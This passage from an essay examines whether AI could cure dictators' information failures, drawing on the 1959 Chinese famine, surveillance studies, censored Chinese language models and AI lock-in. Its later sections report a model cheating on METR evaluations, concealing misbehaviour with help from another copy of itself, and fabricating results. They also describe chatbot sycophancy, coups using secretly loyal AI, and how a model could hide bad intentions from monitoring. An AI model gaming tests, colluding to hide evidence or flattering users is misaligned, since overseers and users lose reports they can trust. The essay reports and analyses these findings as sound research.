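AI matters here because no police force could watch 700 million cameras. Weber writes that the newest Chinese language models can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. Language models can also read far more text than officials can. An official who needs two minutes to read a complaint would need almost 17 years of full-time work to read a million. A model could sort them by place and subject in hours, so a ruler could see if one county had suddenly begun to complain about food.

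### What these tools would have shown in 1959

Satellites would probably have been the most useful of these tools during the Chinese famine, because the central error concerned the size of a crop. A harvest equals the area sown multiplied by the average yield. Satellite images show which fields carry a crop, and repeated images through the season help to show which crop it is. To estimate the yield, analysts use the fact that healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect infrared light. A common index is

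greenness = (infrared − red) / (infrared + red).

A dense crop that reflects 50 per cent of infrared light and 5 per cent of red light has a greenness score of 0.82, while a stunted one that reflects 30 and 15 per cent scores 0.33. Analysts compare these scores with yields measured on the ground to learn how to convert greenness into tons. American agencies tried satellite forecasting on Soviet wheat in the 1970s, and in 1977 they detected a poor spring crop before Moscow announced it.

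Even a rough estimate would have shown that the harvest claims of 1958 were false. With an error of 10 per cent either way, the method would have put that year's harvest between 180 and 220 million tons, far below the official figure of 375 million. The table shows other facts Beijing lacked in 1959 and what modern tools might have added.

| What Beijing did not know | Tool | Likely value |
|---|---|---|
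| The harvest of 1958 was about 200 million tons | Satellites | High, because the official error was so large |
| The harvest of 1959 was 15 per cent smaller still | Satellites | Fairly high, with estimates ready before the main grain collection in October and November |
| Some quotas were larger than the whole crop | Software comparing quotas with satellite estimates | High for whole counties, lower for single communes |
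| The state's granaries did not hold the extra grain | Automatic scales and cameras | High, unless local officials tampered with them |
| Villages were not hiding grain | No direct tool | Moderate, because a low harvest estimate leaves little to hide |
| People were dying | Letters, phone messages and cameras | Uncertain, because local officials would have tried to block them |

A satellite estimate in September would also have removed the delay that Meng and colleagues blame for the outdated quotas. Officials in Xinyang prefecture claimed a harvest of 3.2 million tons when the fields had produced 1.6 million. An estimate with a 20 per cent error would still have put the harvest below 2 million.

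But converting greenness to tons requires accurate measurements from the ground. If analysts had trained their model on the yields that officials reported in 1958, it would have learned to estimate 375 kilograms for a field that produced 200. For the 1959 crop, it would have estimated about 319 million tons instead of the true 170 million, repeating the officials' lie in a figure that looked scientific. To avoid this, Beijing would have needed yields from before the Great Leap, or from sample plots harvested by people who didn't answer to the provinces.

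Satellites also measure the crop before it is harvested, as the Soviet "biological yield" did. A satellite estimate of China's 1958 harvest would have included grain that later rotted in the fields, so it would have been too high, though by far less than the official figure.

Accurate figures would have helped most in the winter of 1958–59, before the leaders cut the area sown to grain. By the following autumn Beijing had corrected part of the exaggeration in the harvest figures, but it still took more grain than before. A map of poor harvests would have undermined Mao's belief that peasants were hiding grain, but somebody would have needed the courage to show it to him after the purge of Peng Dehuai at Lushan.

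### Facial recognition and protest

Nobody has tested whether AI gives a ruler a more accurate picture of his country, but there is better evidence that it helps him control protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with data on almost 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

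The police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after local unrest. This makes its effect hard to measure, because the places with the most unrest also tend to buy the most AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. A statistical procedure chose the combinations of weather that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. In simplified form, they then estimated

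unrest = *a* × favourable weather + *b* × favourable weather × police AI + controls.

If AI helps the police to prevent protest, *a* should be positive and *b* negative. The estimates were 0.92 and −0.23. All quantities are in standard deviations, which measure how much each one varies across places and periods. Where the police had an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by about half, but cameras without AI had no clear effect.

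AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce unrest either, so the result probably isn't just a sign of modern or competent local government. A year after buying AI, the police also hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

In the simplest version of the test, the main estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. Police forces did not receive AI at random, and those that bought a lot of it may have made other changes too. Censorship also makes news reports an imperfect record of protest, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

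They also found that repression helped the industry. Within two years of winning a first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more programs than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, which makes the technology easier for other governments to buy.

But preventing a protest can keep the ruler from learning what people wanted to protest about. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest is useful to Beijing because it reveals problems that local officials would hide. If the police use AI to stop people from gathering, Beijing loses that information unless it finds out about the grievance in another way. Local government could then get worse even as protests become rarer.

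Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already knows whom it is looking for. In 2019, for example, the camera system in the Moscow metro identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had held a one-man protest. He later won a case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights. It is much harder to pick out unknown opponents from millions of people or to find out what those people think.

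### Models trained on a frightened population

An AI model in a dictatorship learns from data supplied by people who are afraid and officials who want to please. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that such a model will reproduce the regime's own assumptions. A dictatorship that relies on machine learning instead of elections, a free press and open protest has no outside source to show when the model is wrong.

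Predictive policing is one of their examples. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of government critics, but the police patrol one more heavily and make 60 arrests there and 40 in the other. A model trained on these arrests recommends sending 60 per cent of patrols to the first district. The police again make 60 per cent of their arrests there, so the forecast seems right. People in that district could at least complain in public or go to court in a democracy, but in a dictatorship the officials who might correct the model often share its bias.

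Farrell and colleagues also point to China's campaign against rural poverty, which Xi Jinping presented as a success that owed much to big data and AI. He later acknowledged flaws, including cases in which officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the poverty statistics. Some of these villagers then fell back into poverty. Even if the computers processed the figures correctly, Beijing could still get a false picture, because the moves had not improved the villagers' lives.

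The essay gives examples but does not test its argument, and Farrell later described its bolder statements as "plausibility claims". The argument is also stronger for data such as police records, which reflect what the police believe, than for measurements of the light reflected by a wheat field, which does not depend on anyone's ideology.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested part of the argument. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, for political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used. He wanted to know how well AI can learn to censor when the people writing the posts already censor themselves.

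Yang found that the AI became less accurate as existing censorship and repression increased. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, accuracy fell further in a crisis because people then begin to say what they really think. The AI was trained on few examples of such language, so it fails when the government most needs it. Yang called this the "digital dictator's dilemma" and later, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the "authoritarian data problem".

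Adding more Chinese posts to the training data made almost no difference. To see why, suppose that one post in 1,000 would contain a certain criticism if people could write freely, but fear and censorship remove 99.9 per cent of these posts. A collection of 10 million posts would then contain 10 examples instead of 10,000. Doubling the collection would add only 10 more, while a million posts from an uncensored site would add about 1,000.

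When Yang added foreign data, in the form of Chinese-language posts from Twitter (now X), accuracy improved significantly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that authoritarian governments might fill the gap with posts from X or Facebook.

The repair is only partial, because people who write in Chinese on a foreign site differ from the population of China and discuss different things. Users inside China also keep inventing puns and euphemisms to get past the censors. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that new algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. But today's large language models learn from text written in many countries, so their training data may already include much of the foreign material that improved his results. His findings therefore probably apply more to the models of that time than to the best current ones.

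*The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and a co-author, warns that censored and propagandistic text from authoritarian states can also influence AI models built in democracies.

Yang measured how well AI censors, which is a slightly different task from informing a ruler, but the two share a difficulty. A government searching people's messages for signs of famine would need to recognise the ways frightened people write about hunger, and better AI would not help if they had stopped writing about it.

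### Ten opponents among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that even if AI could learn to recognize opponents, it would still make mistakes that limit what any dictator can do with it. Such a system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be before the police act. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, a trade-off that Anastasopoulos and Lian call the calibration dilemma.

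Their main example is a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is 99 per cent accurate. If it correctly classifies 99 per cent of each group, then

opponents found = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000.

Only about one in every 1,000 people on the resulting list is a real opponent. Police can investigate everyone on it, which wastes most of their effort and angers thousands of people, or ignore the list and leave the system they bought unused.

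This arithmetic depends on the error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of computing power can change it. If the system correctly cleared 99.999 per cent of innocent people, it would produce only about 10 false alarms. Half the people on the list would then be real opponents, and a few officers could check all of them.

A government could try to reach that rate by raising the existing model's threshold or by building a better model. The table compares the two approaches on the assumption that the risk scores of opponents and of everyone else follow bell curves of the same width, which are further apart in the better model.

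| Innocent people flagged, out of a million | Opponents found by the original model | Opponents found by the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.9 |

With the original model, the government can eliminate most false alarms only by missing about a third of its opponents, a trade-off called the calibration dilemma. With the better model, it can do this while missing hardly any. The rarity of opponents makes detecting them difficult but not impossible.

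A second check can also help. If officers reviewed the 10,000 people on the first list and cleared 99 per cent of the innocent ones, only 100 would remain. This works only if the officers check each case themselves instead of simply trusting the computer. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six surveillance and policing systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found that users often followed the rules so poorly that human oversight meant little, in democracies as well as in autocracies.

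False alarms are also not always a problem for the regime. In Xinjiang, in western China, the police used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out suspicious people, most of them from the Uyghur minority. According to an official bulletin that leaked in 2019, it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and arrested 706. The government seems to have found it acceptable to imprison many harmless people. Stalin's police made a similar choice when they arrested supposed kulaks in 1930.

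### Why greater accuracy may not be enough

If accuracy could keep improving, the claim that better AI cannot help must depend on Anastasopoulos and Lian's other two arguments, which are that people change their behaviour when they know a system is watching them and that officials falsify the data it receives.

Once the police treat certain words, routes or contacts as warning signs, opponents learn to avoid them. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or meet in person. Protesters in Hong Kong hid behind umbrellas and masks and pointed lasers at surveillance cameras. Each change makes the old training data less useful, so the police have to retrain the model, and then people adapt again.

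This is a good reason to doubt that any system will stay 99.999 per cent accurate. It would be hard even to find out whether it had ever been that accurate. To confirm an error rate of one in 100,000, the police would have to test the system on several hundred thousand people they already knew to be loyal, and nobody has a list of such people in a country where people hide their opinions.

But opponents who evade surveillance by avoiding phones or plain language will find it harder to organise, so a system can weaken them even if it seldom identifies them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Anastasopoulos says in the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* that much of AI's power over people comes from their belief that it sees everything.

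That belief also worsens the ruler's information by adding to what Kuran called preference falsification. If the ruler judges people's mood by what they write, they will seem more loyal as their fear grows.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to adapt to the system by suppressing alerts if the central government demands stability and inventing threats if it demands vigilance. Companies that sell the software also have a reason to exaggerate its accuracy. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required large platforms whose recommendation systems can influence public opinion to register details of those systems and carry out their own assessments of them. The central government can therefore inspect more of the technology than before, but it relies partly on reports by the companies it supervises.

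Weber would answer that sensors bypass these people. This is often true for simple physical facts, although Chinese cities tampered with their pollution monitors. Falsifying thousands of video streams would be harder than changing one number in a report. But live video of a street doesn't show whether the people in it are hungry or would support a revolt.

### From seeing to acting

Chinese security agencies have missed large crowds despite their surveillance equipment. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan took up cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, many of them carrying the national flag. Weber writes that the authorities had cameras, drones and AI to monitor the rides for weeks but were still shocked, and he counts the rides and the 2022 protests against zero-Covid as notable failures. Cameras could show the students cycling, but officials still had to judge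 whether a harmless fashion might turn into something else. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) also question the assumption that AI benefits autocracies more than democracies.

Even a ruler who understands what he sees needs people to act on it. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that the people who enforce a regime's orders can shirk, disobey or change sides. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Weber quotes, thinks China's millions of informers have done more than cameras or AI to suppress dissent. Weber expects robots to take over some of this work. For now, Chinese police robots may identify suspicious behaviour but may not arrest anyone.

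Surveillance may matter little in a large revolt, as in Iran. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to find women who broke the law on covering their hair, but many women continued to break it. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces, so the government did not need AI to know that people were angry. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by having its forces fire on the crowds, and that more than 30,000 people may have died.

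Famine relief depends on enforcement too. If Beijing had learned the truth in October 1959, it would still have needed local officials to stop searching for hidden grain and open the granaries. In Xinyang, these were the same officials who had beaten villagers and stopped their letters. A satellite could have shown Beijing where to send food, but Beijing would also have had to replace or restrain the officials who distributed it.

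Better information can also create political problems for China's leaders. They have long let people complain about local officials because this directs anger away from Beijing. Weber notes that a national surveillance centre would make it harder to shift blame this way, because citizens could reasonably ask why a government that sees everything had done nothing about their complaints.

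## AI as adviser to the ruler and as a replacement for officials

Officials in Xinyang lied about the harvest to protect their careers, and sometimes their lives. An AI model has no career, family or pension to lose. A ruler who took its advice, or used it in place of officials, might therefore remove the usual motive for false reports.

### Advice without a career at stake

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI advisers could help prevent such information failures. For the outbreak in Wuhan, he imagined AI systems in the capital that read every local report and newspaper article, work out what is happening, and estimate how much an uncontrolled epidemic would hurt the country and the party. Local officials would have AI advisers too. Bureaucrats tend to avoid blame, and those who followed advice their superiors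 trusted would have an excuse if things went wrong.

That excuse might do more good than the forecasts, because it would make it safer for people who already know the facts to report them. But it works only if superiors accept it. In January 2020, national rules already required doctors in Wuhan to report dangerous diseases within 24 hours, but local officials made them wait.

An AI adviser might also spare the ruler the choice that Egorov and Sonin describe between able ministers who may betray him and loyal ones who misjudge the danger. The table adds an AI adviser to the earlier example of a ruler who is vulnerable in one year out of five. The adviser is as accurate as the competent minister, but no rival can recruit it.

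| Adviser | Years in which the ruler takes a costly precaution | Years in which he falls | Average time in power, if nothing else ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent minister | 14% | 8.6% | about 12 years |
| Mediocre, loyal minister | 44% | 8.0% | about 12 years |
| Competent AI that cannot change sides | 23% | 1.0% | 100 years |

The numbers are invented, but the size of the improvement shows why the idea worries people. A ruler with such an adviser would probably die in office, and whether his system survived him would depend on his successor.

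### Rule that outlives the ruler

The American economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they "did not last very long". The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live fairly normally and moved towards a market economy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan argues that such regimes have ended through military defeat or a change of leader.

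In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left. Together, these figures imply that he gave a single world state a chance of at most about one in five. He favours having many countries partly because people can more easily see which policies work when different ones exist side by side. East Germans could compare their shops with those in West Germany, but the subjects and ruler of a world state would have no other country to compare with their own.

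AI might also solve the problem of succession. Holden Karnofsky argued that the 21st century could be the most important in history, partly because advanced AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he later called the claim about stability a weak point and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, then worked out the argument.

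They argue that an institution run by sufficiently capable AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. A dying ruler has to trust an heir who may privately disagree with him. An AI-run state could instead store exact copies of the systems that govern it, check the working versions against the copies, and replace any that had changed. If each stored copy of an instruction has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in a year, and the state repairs the copies every year by majority vote, the chance of losing the instruction is about 1 in 3,400 a year with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five.

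This conclusion assumes that engineers can make AI do what its owners intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and that no outside power is strong enough to intervene. The copies would also preserve mistakes as faithfully as goals. If the Soviet academy had stored Lysenko's biology this way in 1948, no successor could have quietly dropped it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, deals with a nearer danger, that AI could help people seize or keep power by force. This has always required soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Ceaușescu, for example, fell when the Romanian army stopped defending him. Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove this check in three ways. A head of state might staff the army and government with AI that is loyal to him personally, a developer might build in a secret loyalty to someone else, or a small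 group might get exclusive use of the most powerful systems.

An AI adviser secretly loyal to the person who built it, rather than to the ruler, would be a new kind of information failure. If the ruler had already replaced his officials with the same AI, few people would be left who could notice. Shulman wants AI police and soldiers to refuse illegal orders and several political factions to audit them jointly, but a dictator has obvious reasons to reject both safeguards.

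A regime could also last a long time without being well informed. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, a ruler who can repress people easily enough survives even though he does not know what they think of him. Automated police would make repression easier whether or not AI gave the ruler better advice.

### How agreement misleads

An AI model has no career to protect, but it can still flatter its user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate answers they agree with highly. This encourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate.

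A sycophantic chatbot could mislead even a ruler who reasons perfectly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who adjusts her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. She has to decide which of two possibilities is true, and starts out thinking them equally likely. In each round she voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current beliefs. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, and replies with one of them.

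In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random. In a sycophantic reply, it uses whatever evidence, real or invented, would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten. At each setting they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood.

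A user who takes the chatbot for impartial multiplies her odds on a falsehood by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, for each piece of evidence in its favour. To reach odds of 99 to 1, she needs only 12 more pieces for the falsehood than against it, since 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130. An impartial chatbot would produce such a lead in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations. When every reply was sycophantic, half the conversations ended in false certainty, because the chatbot reinforced whichever opinion the user happened to express first. Even when only 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic, false certainty was measurably more common. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that 50 to 70 per cent of replies are sycophantic across a range of leading models.

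They then tried two remedies. The first was to forbid the chatbot from inventing evidence, so that it could flatter only by choosing among true facts. This made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it. When the user voices the false opinion, the chance that at least one of two true facts supports her is 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a fact picked at random. With ten facts to choose from, the chance would be 99.4 per cent. An assistant with access to a whole country's reports could find true facts to support almost any opinion. Some Chinese villages probably did hide grain in 1959, and a steady supply of these examples would have kept Mao confident that many more were hiding it.

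The second remedy was to warn the user, who then tried to work out how sycophantic the chatbot was and discounted its replies accordingly. The boss does much the same in Prendergast's theory of yes-men, which Chandra and colleagues also cite. The warning helped a lot, especially against heavy flattery, which the user soon noticed. But when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, she was still misled more often than by an impartial chatbot. Once warned, she was more vulnerable to selected truths than to inventions, probably because selection is harder to detect. In his report of March 1941, Golikov likewise arranged much accurate information around a comforting conclusion.

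The simulated user can only learn from the chatbot, while real people can look things up or ask a friend. A totalitarian ruler resembles the simulated user more than most people do. If the AI adviser in the example above played down half the dangers it detected, the ruler would fall in 10.5 per cent of years, more often than with either human minister.

Developers can reduce sycophancy when they notice it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. But OpenAI had millions of users who were free to complain in public, whereas a head of state's private AI adviser would have only one user, who might like being flattered.

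### Models that follow a political line

Chinese developers must also keep their public models within political limits. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers test a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They also sample each source of training data and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful, categories that include political content.

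In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology doesn't fully explain it. The study didn't test the newest models, which may behave differently.

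A ruler would notice if an AI refused to answer, but omissions are harder to spot. Censorship can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model ordinarily wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of the time when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such flaws, did not know the cause but guessed that it may have been an unintended side effect of political training. If so, an AI that helped to run the country might do worse work for politically sensitive regions.

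State propaganda also gets into models without anyone ordering it. Hannah Waight and colleagues, in *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), found wording from Chinese state media in about 1.6 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in a large public set of training data. When they trained a small model further on such texts, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models were also more favourable to it when asked in Chinese than in English. A Chinese leader who consulted one of these models in Chinese might therefore get answers shaped by his own government's propaganda.

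### A private model for the ruler

Communist leaders used to solve a similar problem by printing secret bulletins for themselves and upbeat newspapers for the public. Rulers could do the same with AI by keeping an uncensored model for themselves and giving the public a censored one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to models that an organisation keeps for its own use.

Making such a model is not especially hard. If a filter blocks answers after the model has produced them, engineers can switch it off for certain users. Censorship trained into a model is harder to remove, but in February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Retraining can restore only information that is somewhere in the data. A model can learn about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre from the many foreign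 accounts of it, but nobody abroad has written about how much grain is in a particular county's store.

The people who build and maintain the ruler's private model would still have careers and families to protect. If its output attributed hunger to his favourite policy, he could punish the people who trained it. In 1959 Mao purged Peng Dehuai for a letter criticising the Great Leap Forward, and other Chinese leaders learned not to send him similar criticism. Engineers would learn just as quickly to keep their model from producing it.

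Shulman recognises that the main difficulty is trusting the AI. Someone who asked ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI would be right to be suspicious if it recommended rules that suited OpenAI. Shulman expects the top leaders of a country like China or the United States to have AI that their own allies have built, or at least audited. Dictators would then face an old problem again, because the auditors they trust most may be loyal but mediocre.

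Shulman also suggests training AI to forecast, since anyone can check a forecast against what happened. Engineers can have a model trained only on data up to 2021 predict the events of 2022, and reward it for accurate predictions. Rival groups could train their own models this way and examine the models' internals to see what they represent as true. If the groups all got the same answer, even people who could not follow the technical details would have a reason to believe it.

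Checking forecasts against results should work well for events that a government cannot fake, such as an invasion. It works badly when the government also reports the results, because a model trained to match them learns to predict what officials will announce. A forecast of 200 million tons for China's 1958 harvest would have looked wrong until the state published that figure in 1979, while a forecast of 375 million tons would have looked exactly right for about eight months.

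A ruler may have his own reasons to disbelieve even a good private model. Stalin and Honecker both dismissed accurate reports from their own security services. A ruler would also have some grounds for suspecting that foreigners or plotters had tampered with his AI, since developers cannot yet fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer.

Censored AI might eventually mislead the ruler too. Shulman imagines a party that scores people for loyalty and uses AI to raise the scores. The most sincere believers in the propaganda get the best scores and the best jobs, until the leadership consists of people "driven mad" by the party's own system of control. He thinks outsiders could at least warn such leaders against believing their own propaganda. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve people's grasp of the facts overall, except under regimes that already manage what their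 subjects believe.

### AI in place of officials

Governments have begun to give AI official jobs, or at least official titles. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister appointed an AI system called Diella as "minister" for public contracts, to prevent bribery. In December prosecutors accused the heads of the state agency that had developed Diella of rigging contracts.

An AI official would also have to report on its own work. METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered a problem with this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR normally measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other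 public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these cases.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
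| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. If evaluators had missed the cheating, their estimate of the length of task the model could complete would have been more than twenty times as high. Chinese villagers fooled Mao in much the same way when they transplanted rice into the fields along his route.

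The model also sometimes concealed what it had done. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. In documentation quoted by the trade magazine R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". The tests involved software, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the results can't predict how the model would manage a granary. They do show that false reporting doesn't require fear. A likely cause is that developers reward models in training for passing tests, as Beijing rewarded provinces for large harvests.

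METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse misbehaviour. It praised the company for not training the model on its written reasoning, since a model punished for revealing bad intentions there might only learn to leave them out. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since it might have become better at avoiding detection. Similarly, a ruler who stops hearing bad news has to work out whether conditions have improved or officials have become better at hiding problems.

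OpenAI's lawyers and press office had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR writes that it changed no conclusions because of the review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI operates under American law, and METR was free to describe the terms the two had negotiated. A dictator's AI ministry would probably give an outside tester much less freedom.

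Using one model everywhere would also lose the statistical benefit of many separate observers, whose honest mistakes mostly cancel out. If the model overestimates every crop by 20 per cent, the national total will also be 20 per cent too high, and comparing counties will not reveal the error. To keep that benefit, the state would need models built by different people from different data.

AI officials might also obey too well. In 1959 the commune of Huaidian received a quota slightly larger than its whole harvest, and human officials collected most of it with great brutality. A perfectly obedient AI system would have taken everything. Even a system that reported that the quota was larger than the crop would have helped only if somebody in Beijing had been willing to change it. Ma Longshan's attempt to relieve hunger by letting households farm for themselves began as a local official's departure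 from policy. A ruler who automates his administration to stop disobedience also loses experiments like Ma's, and with them some of the evidence that his policy is wrong.

### AI and the planned economy

In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, predicted that big data would make a planned economy possible. Lange had claimed in the 1960s that a computer could do the calculations, but he underestimated how much computation they required. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), pointed out that the time a standard method needs to find the best plan grows roughly as the number of goods to the power of 3.5. Soviet planners dealt with about 12 million kinds of goods. A computer that could plan for 1,000 goods in one second would need about 6 million years to plan for 12 million.

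With modern computers, the arithmetic is probably no longer the main obstacle to planning an economy. Paul Cockshott, a Scottish computer scientist who supports socialist planning, argues that most products need only a few inputs, so a computer can skip almost all the possible combinations of products and inputs. A plan also doesn't have to be the best one to be useful.

Hayek argued that planners would never get the right numbers to calculate with. AI has weakened part of this argument, because sensors and logistics software can now report the idle machines, surplus stock and half-empty ships he gave as examples of local knowledge. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can turn more and more of what workers know into data that a central office can use. In their view, this removes one of the main reasons for leaving decisions to people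 on the spot. They write largely about firms, but a ministry could buy the same software.

Hayek's followers answer that prices do more than transmit existing data. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023), argue that people discover what things are worth by buying, selling and risking their own money. A sensor can report that a ship is half empty, but whether the ship should wait for more cargo depends on what its owners, crew and customers would give up by waiting. Without a market, many of them would never have had to work that out. On this view, AI cannot learn the missing prices because no market has produced them.

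The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde adds two practical objections in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). People change their behaviour when the rules change, so data from a market economy would be a poor guide to how they would act under a planner. They also have reasons to mislead the planner. If the system sends more steel to factories that seem short of it, a manager gains by running down his stock, and the factory's sensors will accurately record the shortage.

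Walmart finds out when its plans are bad because it pays market prices for its goods, competes with other shops and can lose money. This limits its value as an example for supporters of planning, who often point out that large companies like Walmart plan internally on the scale of a small country. No government has yet handed a whole economy over to AI, and the technology could improve a good deal before one tries.

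AI planning looks much more promising for a simple product in an emergency. With accurate harvest figures, a laptop could have calculated which Chinese provinces needed grain in 1959 and which could spare it. It would have been even more useful alongside open grain markets, where a sudden rise in the price of rice in Xinyang would have shown that the reported harvests were wrong.
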